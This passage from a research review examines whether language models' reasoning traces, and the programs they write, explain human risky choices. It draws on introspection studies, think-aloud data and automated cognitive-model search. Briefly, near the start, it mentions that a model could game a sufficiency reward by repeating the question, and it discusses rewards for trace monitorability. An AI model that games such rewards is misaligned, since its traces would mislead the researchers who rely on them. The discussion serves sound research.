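The other remedy, which needs no examples, is to change the reward. Yu and colleagues added a reward for either causal importance, meaning that the reasoning affects the answer, or sufficiency, meaning that another model can recover the answer from the reasoning. Rewarding one generally improved the other too, and accuracy stayed about the same. A model could earn the sufficiency reward merely by repeating the question in its trace, but sufficiency still improved when the team removed such repetitions before scoring.

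*Monitorability Is Trainable* (Bakker and Anwar, 2026) proposes a related method, which adds a separate training stage that rewards a model for writing traces that are informative about its own output. The method needs neither human labels nor a second model to judge the traces. In the paper's tests, it made the chain of thought more relevant to the final answer, even in models whose reasoning had not been deliberately degraded.

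Either kind of reward would work with Zhu and colleagues' method, since it could use the same choice data. But a trace containing only "about 71% of people will choose B" would be highly informative about the model's output but explain nothing. To encourage explanations, researchers would have to remove stated percentages and verdicts before scoring a trace, as in the stricter swap.

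## What people's own reports add and where they mislead

Even if a trace fully determined the model's prediction, it would still describe a group rather than any individual. Zhu and colleagues trained the model on choice proportions, which don't show what any one participant was thinking, or even which option that person chose. When a trace for the $27 problem includes the claim that some people will prefer the guaranteed money, it doesn't identify those people or show whether they always prefer it.

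### One percentage, several processes

Suppose a group of people face the $27 problem twice. The table shows three ways the group could choose option B 71% of the time overall.

| What people do | Choices for B | People who choose the same option twice |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone wavers, choosing B with a probability of 71% each time | 71% | 59% |
| 71% always take the higher expected value, and 29% always take the option with the better worst outcome | 71% | 100% |
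| 76% follow the expected-value rule and 24% the worst-outcome rule, but everyone slips 10% of the time | 71% | 82% |

A theory of these choices should describe one process and its noise if everyone wavers, but two processes if there are two groups with opposite rules. In the second case, no participant resembles the average.

Other problems can rule out some of these possibilities. If B's $25 outcome rose to $28, even its worst outcome would beat the sure $27, so both groups would always choose B. But the noisy expected-value formula that gives 71% for the original problem would predict only about 80%.

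But no number of problems can rule out every rival theory. Suppose each person has a fixed price for taking a gamble and always sticks to it. One person accepts whenever the gamble is worth at least $2 more than the alternative, another requires at least $10 more, and others enjoy gambling enough to accept slightly less. If these prices vary across the population in the right way, the proportion of people choosing each option will match the noisy formula on every problem in the dataset. These proportions therefore can't distinguish a population of identical people who choose inconsistently from one of consistent people who differ.

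Only repeated choices by the same person can distinguish those two theories. The choices13k experiment included such repeats, but the pooled proportions don't preserve them. In *On the use of foundation models in cognitive science*, Shah, Warstadt and colleagues (2026) warn that a model can match a group's average while missing how its members differ. They recommend treating such differences as something to explain.

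### Asking people why they chose

Even a complete record of someone's choices wouldn't show what they were thinking about. Researchers could ask, but psychologists have argued since the 1970s about how far to trust the answers.

In *Telling More Than We Can Know*, Nisbett and Wilson (1977) argued that people often cannot report accurately what influenced their judgments. In one study, 52 passers-by judged which of four pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. The pairs were identical, but people chose the rightmost pair almost four times as often as the leftmost. Nobody mentioned position as a reason, and when the interviewers asked about it directly, nearly everyone denied that it had mattered.

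Nisbett and Wilson argue that when people give a reason for a response, they judge what would plausibly cause it, using theories shared within their culture, rather than remembering how they decided. A stocking's knit is a plausible reason for liking it, unlike its place on a table. Such reports are correct only when the plausible cause happens to be the real one.

The researchers tested this with an experiment in which women read a job application. They varied five details, such as whether the applicant was attractive or had spilled coffee during her interview. The women judged the applicant in four ways and reported how each detail had affected each judgment. The researchers calculated the actual effects by comparing the judgments of women who had read different versions. Observers who never saw the application guessed what effect each detail would have. The figures below are correlations,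 where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none.

| Judgment | Participants' reports and actual effects | Participants' reports and observers' guesses |
|---|---|---|
| How intelligent she was | .94 | .99 |
| How much they liked her | −.31 | .89 |
| How sympathetic she would be | .14 | .84 |
| How flexible she would be | .11 | .77 |

Participants' reports resembled the observers' guesses, whether or not the reports were accurate. On intelligence, the observers' guesses correlated with the actual effects at .98 and were about as accurate as the reports. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that a report shows self-knowledge only if it is more accurate than an outsider's guess from a description of the situation.

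The trained model is such an outsider. It works from a description of two gambles, and its training text included much the same theories about why people do things. If participants said they took the $27 because it was guaranteed, and the model's trace contained the same reason, the agreement could come entirely from a shared theory, which could be wrong.

Nisbett and Wilson acknowledged that they had chosen situations in which they expected people to be wrong, although their own predictions turned out to be no better than the participants' reports. They also accepted that some people may have denied the effect of position to avoid looking silly, and that people might report more accurately if researchers interrupted them in the middle of a judgment or told them to watch their own thinking.

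### Thinking aloud instead of explaining

Ericsson and Simon (1980), in *Verbal Reports as Data*, describe when researchers can rely on what people say. In their model, people can report what they are paying attention to because it is in short-term memory. Someone multiplying 17 by 45 mentally has to remember intermediate results such as 315 and can report them, while someone adding 3 and 4 retrieves 7 directly and has nothing more to report. Practice makes more of a task automatic, which leaves less to report.

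They therefore distinguish thinking aloud from explaining. People who think aloud voice their thoughts as they occur, which may slow them down a little but shouldn't change the thoughts. People who have to explain themselves must attend to things they might otherwise have ignored, and may have to infer an answer. Nisbett and Wilson's interviewers asked for explanations. In other studies from their review, researchers asked too long afterwards, or asked about something participants could not have observed, such as why they had behaved differently from people in another condition.

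People's reports can be very accurate when researchers ask for them at the right time. In one card-sorting experiment that Ericsson and Simon describe, people put the card where they had said they would on all but 11 of 34,408 trials. Ericsson and Simon also argue that gaps in a report don't invalidate the rest of it. If someone considering the $27 problem says "ten percent of 92 is 9.20", that is good evidence that they did a calculation, whereas a report that doesn't mention arithmetic is much weaker evidence that they did none.

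Nisbett and Wilson disagree with Ericsson and Simon less than it first appears. Nisbett and Wilson accept that people know what they are attending to, what they plan to do, and some intermediate results of their thinking. Ericsson and Simon point out that their model allows people to report these same things. But a theory of choice also has to identify causes. A participant could truthfully report noticing the $92 and then choosing B without knowing whether the $92 was the reason.

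### Reasons for choices that nobody made

*Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome* (Johansson, Hall and colleagues, 2005) describes a way to catch individual people giving false reasons. The researchers showed 120 participants 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. After some choices, the experimenter handed the participant the chosen photograph and asked for an explanation. For three pairs, the experimenter used a conjuring trick with a hidden card to hand over the rejected photograph instead.

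Participants noticed the swap immediately in only 46 of 354 swapped trials (13%). The team put total detection at no more than 26%, even after counting people who mentioned a swap in a later interview. Swaps between similar faces were no harder to notice than swaps between dissimilar ones. People noticed more swaps when they had unlimited time to look, but they still noticed no more than 27% immediately.

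In most of the swapped trials, people explained a choice they hadn't made. Three raters who didn't know which explanations were which found no difference in confidence, detail or emotion between these and explanations of real choices. Some participants cited features that only the swapped face had, such as dark hair when they had chosen a blonde woman. Others described the face they had originally chosen, for example by praising a smile while holding a photograph of a solemn woman. Some of them therefore still had access to the real choice.

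*How something can be said about Telling More Than We Can Know* (Hall, Johansson and colleagues, 2006) presents swapping photographs as a way to continue Nisbett and Wilson's research. The earlier studies could show only that the reasons a group gave left out something that had influenced its choices. By swapping a photograph, researchers can sometimes show that an individual's stated reason is false.

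The result doesn't contradict Ericsson and Simon, because these participants were explaining a finished choice, not thinking aloud. But it undermines one way of checking the model's traces, which is to show people a trace after they have chosen and ask whether it describes their reasoning. People who defend a face they rejected may also accept a plausible explanation, such as risk aversion, that played no part in their choice.

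More recent evidence is more favourable to self-knowledge. *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes* (Morris, Carlson and colleagues, 2025) reports five studies in which people chose between options that differ in several ways, such as homes to rent, and then reported how they believed they had decided. The researchers used computational models to infer how each person had decided and compared the result with that person's report. People were more accurate about themselves than informed outside observers were, which is the standard Nisbett and Wilson had set. The inferred processes could be wrong in some cases, but it isn't obvious why that would favour participants over observers.

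### Whether talking changes the thinking

Think-aloud reports would be of little use if talking changed how people decide. To test whether it does, Wurgaft and colleagues compared 640 people who thought aloud in their Game of 24 experiment with 60 who were not asked to speak.

| | Thinking aloud | Control group |
|---|---|---|
| Problems solved | 49% | 53% |
| Average response time | 125.1 seconds | 117.7 seconds |

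The difference in speed was significant (p = .008), and the difference in success came close (p = .067). But both groups found the same problems hard. The share of people who solved each problem correlated at .79 between the groups, only slightly below the .83 between random halves of the think-aloud group. Talking seems to slow people down and may make them slightly less successful, but nothing in these results suggests that it changes how they reason. That is what Ericsson and Simon predicted. Wurgaft and colleagues also cite a 2011 analysis of 94 studies, which found no evidence that thinking aloud changes behaviour, although a 1989 study found that it can.

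This evidence is reassuring but indirect, since people could find the same problems hard while solving them in a different way. The Game of 24 also requires deliberate arithmetic, whereas people can choose between two gambles at a glance. Asking them to talk might lead some to calculate when they would otherwise have gone with the appealing $92. A control group that chose in silence would show whether talking changed how often people chose each gamble.

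People also sometimes say nothing relevant to the task. Wurgaft and colleagues discarded 1,240 of their 6,400 recordings for this reason. The share could be higher for quick choices between gambles.

### Adding think-aloud reports to choices

Xie, Jagadish and colleagues (2026), in *Think-Aloud Reshapes Automated Cognitive Model Discovery Beyond Behavior*, tested what such reports add in risky choice. They used data from 72 people who each talked through 19 choices between two options, based on problems that Kahneman and Tversky published in 1979. A language model searched for a cognitive model of each person, written as a short program, once from the choices alone and once from the choices and transcripts together. Two of the team, Hanbo Xie and Robert Wilson, also worked on the study by Zhu and colleagues.

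The team scored the programs on 10 choices per person that they had left out of the language model's prompt. They used the Bayesian Information Criterion (BIC), which improves with more accurate predictions and worsens with more adjustable parameters. They ran each search 10 times and kept the best program. The search also used the same 10 choices per person to select promising programs, so the scores probably make the programs in both conditions look better than they are.

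With the transcripts, the score improved for 43 of the 72 people (59.7%), and the average improvement was statistically significant (t(71) = −3.41, p = .001). The count alone is less convincing, because 72 coin flips would give a split at least that uneven about one time in eight. The evidence therefore depends on how large the improvements were.

Xie and colleagues then sorted the programs into three main families by their structure:

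- explicit comparators, which calculate a value for each option and compare the two directly, for example by subtracting one from the other
- integrated utility programs, which transform the payoffs and probabilities and combine them within each option before any comparison
- rule-based programs, which apply conditions before combining the information into a choice

For 69.4% of participants, the best program came from a different family when the transcripts were included. Of the participants whose best program was an explicit comparator based on their choices alone, 57% were best described by integrated utility once the transcripts were added.

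Given the same person's choices, the same language model usually proposed a different kind of mechanism when it was also given what the person had said. If this result holds up, it is a serious problem for theories inferred from choices alone. The model that Zhu and colleagues trained had even less information, with neither transcripts nor individual choices.

However, the study is small and the published report is very short. The most important missing comparison is with a second run of the choices-only search. A language model's proposals vary from run to run, so some people would change family even with no new information. If the three families were equally common and the search picked among them at random, 67% of people would change, which is close to the observed 69.4%. The real baseline may well be lower, but measuring it would require that second run.

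The families may also differ less than their names suggest. A program that subtracts one option's value from the other's and turns the difference into a probability can make exactly the same predictions as one that weighs the two values without subtracting them. Xie and colleagues describe the changes as concrete and not superficial, but they don't report how often a person's two programs predicted different choices.

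They also conclude that the transcripts help to identify mechanisms that researchers cannot recover from behaviour alone. That goes beyond their evidence, because the search used only nine of each person's 19 choices, with the other 10 held out. Transcripts may be especially helpful when choices are that scarce, and a few hundred choices from the same person might have led to the same mechanism without transcripts.

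### From a model's trace to a person's thoughts

Any comparison between a model and people needs a linking hypothesis, an assumption about which feature of the model corresponds to which feature of human behaviour. Shah and colleagues use "process-trace linking" to mean the assumption that properties of a model's intermediate text correspond to how people process the same problem. Their main example is length. If a model writes more before answering a harder problem, researchers might compare the extra text with the extra time people take.

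Zhu and colleagues make a stronger assumption, because they are interested in what the traces contain. They can hardly mean that people go through the whole text. A typical trace is roughly 400 to 500 words, which would take about three minutes to say aloud, and people who earned so little for 20 problems are unlikely to have deliberated that long over each choice. At most, part of the trace corresponds to something people do, and a theory would have to specify which part.

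Shah and colleagues warn that a trace may not reflect how the model reached its answer, and that even when it does, people may reach the same answer by a different process. Features of the text may also come from the instructions, such as a prompt that demands JSON, or from habits of style. Shah and colleagues advise researchers to concentrate on cases where rival theories disagree, and to compare models with people on several measures, such as response times, errors and verbal reports.

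Some researchers who use language models in place of human participants treat a model's stated reasons as evidence that it behaves like a person. In *This human study did not involve human subjects*, Hullman, Broska and colleagues (2026) group this with other partial checks that cannot rule out systematic bias. They consider such checks good enough for exploring ideas but not for confirming them.

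Human reports are imperfect too, and psychologists still use them. This is a fair defence of using a model's traces when the comparison is with explanations that people give after choosing. If Nisbett and Wilson are right, participants explain their choices using the same plausible causes as any outside observer, so a well-written trace might be worth as much as a participant's answer. Morris and colleagues' results suggest that participants usually have some advantage over observers, but not that their explanations are always right.

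The reply is much weaker for thinking aloud. Participants may report their decisions inaccurately, but someone who mutters "ten percent of 92" is calculating at that moment, and Ericsson and Simon explain how such a thought reaches speech. The model's trace has no comparable connection to a participant's thoughts, because the model's training on these gambles included only what crowds chose.

Researchers could still test whether the traces match people's own reports better than an outsider's guesses do. They could record people thinking aloud about a few hundred problems from choices13k, label the transcripts and the traces with the same scheme, and measure how well the labels match on each problem. For comparison, they would need to do the same with the untrained backbone's traces and with psychologists' guesses about what people would say. If the trained model's traces matched the transcripts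 no better than these did, its training would have improved its predictions without bringing its explanations closer to what people report thinking.

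## Turning a verbal account into a program that can be tested

Researchers can also test a verbal account by rewriting it as equations or code that gives a number for every problem, then comparing those numbers with people's choices. They don't need to ask people what they were thinking.

For example, the remark that some people will prefer the guaranteed money in the $27 problem could refer to risk aversion or the certainty effect. One formula for risk aversion has people subtract 8.6 cents from a gamble's value for every dollar of its standard deviation. For the certainty effect, people could add $1.72 to the value of a guaranteed payoff. If people choose equally consistently under both formulas, each can predict that 71% of choices will be option B. But if option A had a 99% chance of paying $27 instead of a guarantee, the first formula would predict 74% for B and the second 82%. An experiment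 with a few hundred people could show which prediction is closer.

Rewriting an account as a program also makes its faithfulness less important. The program's predictions can be tested against human behaviour whether the language model that suggested it was describing its own working or repeating a textbook.

### DeepSeek-R1's two-step strategy

The preprint of *Centaur* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2024) works through an example from an experiment in which people chose the better of two fictitious products 96 times. *Automated scientific minimization of regret* (Binz, Rmus and colleagues, 2025) describes the task in more detail. Four experts approve or disapprove of each product, and participants know each expert's validity (90%, 80%, 70% or 60%). Validity is the probability that, when an expert approves of only one of the two products, that product is better.

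The original study considered three strategies. Each gives the experts weights, and a product's value is the sum of the weights of the experts who approve of it.

| Strategy | Weights, from most to least valid expert |
|---|---|
| Weighted-additive | 0.9, 0.8, 0.7, 0.6 |
| Equal weighting | 1, 1, 1, 1 |
| Take-the-best | 1, 0.5, 0.25, 0.125 |

Take-the-best means following the most valid expert who approves of only one product. The weights produce this choice because each is larger than the sum of all later weights.

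The team asked DeepSeek-R1 to explain the participants' behaviour. One of its explanations was that people pick the product with more approvals and, if the products are tied, follow the most valid expert. Both parts were familiar, but the team knew of nobody who had combined them this way.

They turned this explanation into a rule that uses the take-the-best weights when the products have equally many approvals and equal weights otherwise. The probability of choosing a product is proportional to the exponential of β times its value, where β is fitted to each participant. If β is 0, the person guesses. If β is 2, they choose the product with one more approval 88% of the time.

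The equations contain assumptions that are missing from DeepSeek-R1's explanation. One is that people make mistakes, but make fewer when one product has many more approvals. Another is that if the most valid expert approves of both tied products, people turn to the next expert. If the rule predicts poorly, one of these additions could be the cause.

The team compared models using the Akaike information criterion (AIC), where lower is better:

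AIC = 2 × (number of fitted parameters) + 2 × (negative log-likelihood)

The negative log-likelihood measures how badly a model predicted the choices. For each choice, it adds the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the option the person chose. A probability of 80% adds 0.22 and a probability of 10% adds 2.30. An extra parameter improves the AIC only if it reduces this total by more than 1.

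| Model | AIC |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1's strategy | 181.7 |
| Centaur | 72.5 |
| Revised strategy | 71.7 |

These scores are presumably totals over several participants, since someone who guessed on all 96 trials would have an AIC of only about 133. DeepSeek-R1's strategy did better than all three strategies from the original study but much worse than Centaur.

### Finding the responses that a rule misses

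To improve the rule, the team used scientific regret minimisation, which Agrawal, Peterson and Griffiths introduced in 2020. A rule's wrong predictions don't reliably show what it lacks, because people also make careless or random choices that no theory could predict. The method therefore compares the rule's predictions with those of an accurate model that nobody can interpret. If both give a response a probability of 10%, the response may just be noise. If the rule gives it 10% and the other model gives it 90%, the response was predictable and the rule is missing something.

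Researchers usually need a large dataset from the same task to train an accurate model. This experiment had fewer than 100 participants, but Centaur could already predict their choices.

Binz and colleagues looked at the ten responses where Centaur's advantage was largest. In the ones they show, people had chosen the product with fewer approvals, apparently because a more valid expert had approved of it. For example, if only the 90% expert approves of product A, while the 70% and 60% experts approve of product B, DeepSeek-R1's strategy favours B by two approvals to one, but these participants would have chosen A.

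The team therefore replaced the strict two-step rule with a weighted average of the two sets of weights:

weight of an expert = σ × (take-the-best weight) + (1 − σ) × (equal weight)

Here σ is a number between 0 and 1, fitted to each person. If σ is 0.75, the experts' weights are 1, 0.63, 0.44 and 0.34. Product A is then worth 1 and product B 0.78, so the person will tend to choose A. Anyone with a σ above about 0.62 will prefer A.

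The revised rule matched Centaur, but it had some advantages. The team fitted its two parameters to the same choices they used to score it, and the responses that inspired the revision came from the same participants. The AIC penalises extra parameters, but it doesn't account for choosing a formula after looking at the data. A test on new participants would be stronger.

*Automated scientific minimization of regret* removes the researcher from this process. A program fits the current rule to each participant and selects every response whose log-likelihood is at least 0.05 higher under Centaur than under the rule. A response passes this low threshold if the rule gives it a probability of 90% and Centaur gives it 95%. The program then sends these responses and the rule's code to Qwen3-32B, a reasoning model that writes a revised rule, and the cycle repeats.

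The team ran this ten times from each of the three original strategies. After five cycles, the average AIC was 80.72 (standard deviation 17.05), and the best rule scored 71.73. Several rules gave extra weight to the most valid expert, much as the researchers' own revision had. The team prompted Qwen3-32B to return only code, so a person still had to work out what the new rules meant.

The method also depends on what makes Centaur's predictions accurate. If Centaur predicts a response from the participant's habits earlier in the session, the response will count as predictable even though the experts' ratings don't explain it. Revising the rule to fit that response could then make the theory of how people use ratings worse.

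### Searching through candidate programs

Other researchers have a language model write many programs and use data to select among them. *Generating Computational Cognitive Models using Large Language Models* (Rmus, Jagadish and colleagues, 2025) introduces one such method, GeCCo. It gives a language model a description of the task, some participants' data and a code template, and asks for three programs, each a different model of how people decide. GeCCo fits each program to other participants' data and scores it by BIC, which works like AIC but usually penalises extra parameters more. The next prompt includes the best program so far. After ten rounds, the researchers test the best program on a third set of participants.

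On the same product task, GeCCo's best program had a BIC of 39.40. The best model from the literature, which infers a weight for each expert from people's choices, had a BIC of 51.97. GeCCo's program multiplies each expert's validity by a discount factor once for every step down the list. With a factor of 0.5, the weights are 0.9, 0.4, 0.175 and 0.075, which give the same choices as take-the-best. With a factor of 1, the program is the weighted-additive strategy.

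*Discovering Symbolic Cognitive Models from Human and Animal Behavior* (Castro, Tomasev and colleagues, 2025) uses an evolutionary search instead. The language model writes variations on existing programs, and the programs that best fit the data become the starting points for the next round. The resulting programs outperformed the best existing models of how three species learn from rewards. *AI-Discovered Cognitive Models Reveal Novel Insights into Human and Animal Learning* reports similar results on five datasets from people, rats, flies and monkeys.

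Kwon, Seo and Lee (2026) point out in *Discovering Structurally Plausible and Interpretable Cognitive Models with Large Language Models* that a search that rewards fit can favour programs that use outcomes the person hadn't seen yet, or even the choice being predicted. In Python, an index of −1 refers to the last item in a list, so a small indexing error can make the first prediction depend on the final response. To catch such errors, their system alters later data and rejects any program whose earlier predictions change. It also checks for parameters that duplicate each other, because researchers can't interpret a "learning rate" if another parameter could produce the same behaviour.

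Programs may also accumulate unnecessary parts. In the system that Prystawski and colleagues built, a language model first writes a theory in words and then translates it into code. Its best program for judging the randomness of coin flips has 17 parameters for the whole group and six more for each participant, while the most complex published theory they started from has seven in total. The team tested the programs by removing mechanisms one at a time. In a task about guessing which object a speaker means, they could remove five from the best program with almost no loss of accuracy. One of these depended on whether a picture was in colour, although every picture was. But much of the remaining complexity improved the predictions.

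### Clues from a model's internal activity

People's choices and a description of the task may not give a language model enough information to propose the right mechanism. In *NeuroCogMap Reveals Cognitive Organization of Large Language Models*, Sun, Lu and colleagues (2026) add information about what happens inside a model as it predicts those choices. They used a sparse autoencoder to break the activity of Gemma-2-2B into simpler features, grouped these into 270 units, and had another language model describe what each unit does.

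They tested this on a two-step task. Each first choice usually leads to one of two situations but sometimes to the other, and a second choice there may earn a reward. The standard theory is that people combine planning, based on where each first choice tends to lead, with a habit of repeating choices that have been rewarded. The team found participants whose choices the language model predicted better than this theory did. They gave GPT-5.2 a summary of the units associated with this advantage, together with the behavioural data, and asked it to propose mechanisms. A second agent turned the proposals into code. For comparison, the same agents worked from the behavioural data alone.

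| Model | Fitted parameters | AIC, first dataset | AIC, second dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard theory | 5 | 268.77 | 478.29 |
| Proposed from behaviour | 18 | 268.73 | 473.53 |
| Proposed from behaviour and internal activity | 24 | 262.45 | 465.95 |

The third model has the lowest AIC on both datasets. Its balance between planning and habit varies with uncertainty, and it includes tiredness and missed responses.

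The scores come from participants whom the agents hadn't seen, but the team refitted all the parameters to each of those participants and scored the model on the same choices. Only the penalty for extra parameters therefore protects against overfitting, and the result depends on its size. AIC adds 2 points per parameter. BIC would add about 5.5 in the first dataset, which has 250 trials per person, and 6 in the second. Under BIC, the standard theory would score much better on both datasets. The internal activity seems to have been a useful source of ideas, but it is less clear that people use the extra mechanisms.

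### Changing what a model can see

Researchers sometimes use an accurate model in place of people to find out what information matters. They remove or alter part of its input and check how much less accurate its predictions become. Xie (2026), in *Better Behavioral Prediction, More Faithful Model Ablations*, tested whether this leads to correct conclusions about the process that produced the choices.

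Xie simulated people who repeatedly choose among four slot machines whose payoffs drift over time. The simulated people learn from rewards and also tend to repeat or avoid their last choice, and Xie could set how much each factor mattered. After training several models on the simulated choices, Xie gave each model one person's real choices paired with another person's rewards. Xie also gave this altered history to the true process, which was known.

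When the simulated people relied on rewards alone, the swap raised the average negative log-likelihood per choice by 2.067 for the true process but by only 0.194 for a fine-tuned Llama model with 70 billion parameters. The Llama model had learned to predict well without relying much on rewards, because someone's past choices already reveal a lot about which machines have paid off. A researcher who saw only the model's small increase might wrongly conclude that people hardly use rewards.

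The table shows each model's prediction error and its mismatch, which measures how far the changes in its choice probabilities were from the changes in the true process. Lower values are better for both.

| Model | Prediction error | Mismatch after the swap |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned Llama | 0.392 | 0.539 |
| Recurrent network | 0.412 | 0.501 |
| Small transformer | 0.463 | 0.592 |
| Simple reward-learning equation | 0.556 | 0.407 |

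The simple equation was the worst predictor but responded most like the true process. In a second task, where people searched a grid for rewards, Llama beat the simple equation on both measures, so the first result isn't a general rule. A model's accuracy therefore doesn't show whether it uses information the way people do.

The result also applies to experiments that delete parts of a trace. If removing the expected values changes the choice model's prediction, the prediction depends on them, but people may not use them. However, Xie studied sequences of choices, where earlier choices can stand in for rewards, while Zhu and colleagues' model is given one problem at a time, without any earlier choices.

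### Programs compared with traces

A program is easier to test than a trace. Researchers can fit it, compare it with a rival and remove one mechanism at a time, as Prystawski and colleagues did. DeepSeek-R1's strategy sounded reasonable, and the team could see how much it missed only after turning it into a formula. A list of mechanism labels makes no predictions, so it can't be shown to fail in this way.

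Programs can also preserve new combinations of old ideas. If GPT-4.1 had labelled DeepSeek-R1's explanation using only established terms, it would probably have returned "equal weighting" and "take-the-best" and lost the order of the two steps, which was the new part. A program can also contain something that has no name yet. One of Rmus and colleagues' programs for a learning task keeps a separate set of values for the rewards people could have had if they had chosen differently. But a language model still has to propose each program, so the search is limited to ideas the model can come up with.

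Searching for programs can also take little compute. GeCCo takes at most eight hours on four A100 chips for each task, or 32 chip-hours. Zhu and colleagues' training run took 320 chip-hours on faster chips. The automated version of scientific regret minimisation needs only one chip, though it relies on Centaur, which took about five days to train on a single A100.

The main disadvantage is that a program can use only the information its author turns into variables. As Zhu and colleagues point out, a language model can work directly from a task description in ordinary language. A trace for the $27 problem could say that people would feel foolish if they gave up guaranteed money and won only $25. To put this in a program, a researcher would have to decide how foolish people feel about losing $2 and whether the feeling grows with the amount. The feeling might also depend on how the experimenter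 words the choice, which a program that takes only payoffs and probabilities would miss. Traces may therefore be most useful as a source of ideas for programs, provided someone keeps the original text to check what the translation left out.

### Different programs that fit the same choices

Even a program that fits very well may not describe how people decide. Binz and colleagues conclude from their revised rule that people combine heuristics instead of following a weighted-additive strategy. But the revised rule adds two weighted sums, and the result is another weighted sum. If σ is 0.3, its weights are 1, 0.85, 0.78 and 0.74, while the weighted-additive strategy's weights, scaled so that the first is 1, are 1, 0.89, 0.78 and 0.67. The better fit is evidence that people's weights differ from the stated validities, but someone could use those weights without combining heuristics.

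GeCCo's program uses another formula to describe the same behaviour. With a discount factor of 0.75, its scaled weights are 1, 0.67, 0.44 and 0.28, while the revised rule's weights with a σ of 0.75 are 1, 0.63, 0.44 and 0.34. Both formulas score the same product higher for every possible pair of ratings. Their predictions of how often people will choose it differ only slightly, and 96 choices per person would rarely be enough to detect the difference.

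A new experiment could distinguish GeCCo's program from the revised rule, because the program uses the experts' validities and the rule uses only their order. Suppose the validities were 90%, 89%, 88% and 87%, and people had to choose between a product approved only by the first expert and one approved by the second and fourth. With the same settings as before, the revised rule would still favour the first product, but GeCCo's program would now favour the second.

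This would show whether people take the size of the validities into account, but not whether they add anything up. Someone could look at the best expert's ratings first, check the others only when unsure, and still make much the same choices that either formula predicts. To find out, researchers could hide the ratings and record which ones people uncover, and in what order.

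## When a plausible account counts as an explanation

Researchers can score a program by comparing its numerical predictions with people's choices, but they can't score a chain of thought in ordinary language this way. The simplest alternative is to ask readers whether it makes sense.

### What readers' ratings measure

Twenty unpaid volunteers compared traces for Zhu and colleagues, judging ten pairs each, and preferred the trained model's trace in 61.5% of trials. Ten came from psychology or cognitive science, seven from computer science and three from business or economics. On average, they rated their own knowledge of risky decision-making at 3.5 out of 5. With so few raters, the true preference rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 51% to 72%.

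Training therefore probably made the traces somewhat more convincing to academics. The ratings can't show that the traces became more accurate about people, because the raters knew nothing about the participants. The raters could notice a wrong multiplication or a conclusion that contradicted earlier steps, but they could only guess whether anyone took the $27 because it was guaranteed, using much the same general knowledge as the model had. The trained model's traces also mentioned more psychological factors, and raters who had studied psychology may have given them higher ratings for the familiar vocabulary.

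GPT-4.1's ratings are harder to interpret. They rose slightly, levelled off and then dipped, and Zhu and colleagues conclude that the quality of the reasoning largely stopped improving after the first epoch. But they had GPT-4.1 give a single score for both the reasoning and the prediction, so nobody can tell which of the two the ratings reflect. The printed prompt also leaves out what people chose, so GPT-4.1 had to rate even the prediction by how plausible it looked.

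Psychologists' ratings of traces would be more informative if researchers could check them against a known answer. Researchers could generate artificial choices from a rule, then ask psychologists who don't know the rule to rate traces that explain the choices in different ways. If the psychologists preferred traces about risk aversion even when the rule was to avoid complicated gambles, their approval of a trace about real people would be weak evidence that it was true.

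Zhu and colleagues also discuss using ratings as the reward in training, with either experts or a stronger language model as the judge. They point out that using experts would require far more judgments than anyone has collected. It would also spoil the ratings as a check, because the model would learn to write whatever the judges approved of.

### Three claims about a decision

Wenshuo Wang's position paper *LLMs Should Not Yet Be Credited with Decision Explanation* separates three claims that researchers often treat as one, using the study by Zhu and colleagues as an example. The table shows how each claim applies to that study.

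| Claim | Evidence that would support it | Evidence from Zhu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| The model predicts decisions | Accurate predictions on new problems | An error of .0148 on the test problems |
| The model produces rationales | Readers find its accounts coherent and informative | A 61.5% preference for its traces |
| The model explains decisions | Tests that tie the account to something specific that shaped people's choices | Only tests of the model and the method, such as the trace swap |

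Success on the first two claims doesn't establish the third. One system could predict choices by recognising patterns in the numbers, and a second could write a sensible paragraph about each prediction. Together they would satisfy the first two rows of the table, even though the paragraphs would have nothing to do with how anyone decided.

Wang considers traces that help a model predict the best evidence that researchers commonly offer, because they come from a system trained on real behaviour. Wang thinks such traces may justify crediting a model with suggesting explanations worth testing. The general rule is to credit a model with the strongest claim that the evidence supports.

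### What an explanation would need

Wang sets four requirements for the third claim. The first is to state what the explanation is about. "Risk aversion" in the $27 problem could refer to the value people place on extra dollars, to a rule such as "take the option with the better worst outcome", to people looking mainly at the guaranteed amount, or to a cautious minority who always take A. These are different theories, and a researcher who doesn't choose between them can claim success whichever one fits. An explanation may combine several, but the researcher then has to specify whether they are competing accounts, joint causes, successive steps or differences between people.

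The second requirement is to rule out systems that could produce the same results without explaining anything. Wang lists five kinds:

- a model that predicts choices and gives no reasons
- a predictor followed by a narrator, which writes reasons for the prediction
- a model that learns what people chose and then writes reasons for it
- a model that recognises the type of problem and repeats the textbook explanation or a published experiment
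- a model that researchers selected because judges found its reasons convincing

A study only needs to address the rival accounts that its own design makes plausible. For Zhu and colleagues, an obvious rival is the predictor with a narrator, which they already have the parts to build. One of their supervised copies could supply a percentage for each test problem, and the untrained backbone could then write a paragraph arguing for that percentage. Researchers could remove the stated percentages from these paragraphs and from the trained model's traces, then test which set readers prefer, which mechanism labels GPT-4.1 finds in each, and how well a third model predicts choices from each. If the narrator's paragraphs did as well as the traces on all three tests, none of the tests could count as evidence of explanation. If the traces led to better predictions, they would contain something that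 the narrator couldn't reconstruct from the answer, though it might still not be true of people.

Third, the evidence has to suit the kind of explanation. To test whether the $92 prize draws people's attention, researchers could track eye movements. To test whether people follow a certain rule, they would need gambles on which that rule and its rivals lead to different choices. Wang doesn't propose a universal score, because a measure that suits one claim may be irrelevant to another. Where researchers can't run experiments, they may be able to use natural experiments or changes over time. If those aren't available either, they should usually present the account as a hypothesis.

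The last requirement is to limit the claim to what the tests covered. If an account passed tests on online workers choosing between small gambles, that wouldn't show that it explains why people choose a pension.

Many of psychologists' own equations would struggle to meet this demanding standard, because rival equations often fit the same choices. That is a reason to apply the standard to those equations too. A more serious difficulty is that Wang doesn't specify how clearly an account must beat its rivals, so two researchers could follow all four requirements and still disagree about whether an account counts as an explanation.

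### A test for loss aversion

Loss aversion makes a good test case because it was the third most common label GPT-4.1 gave to the trained model's traces. Wang suggests using pairs of gambles that separate loss aversion from risk aversion and from a comparison of expected values. In the first problem of a simple pair, people can accept or decline a gamble with an even chance of winning $20 or losing $10. The second problem adds $10 to every outcome, so people choose between a sure $10 and an even chance of $30 or nothing.

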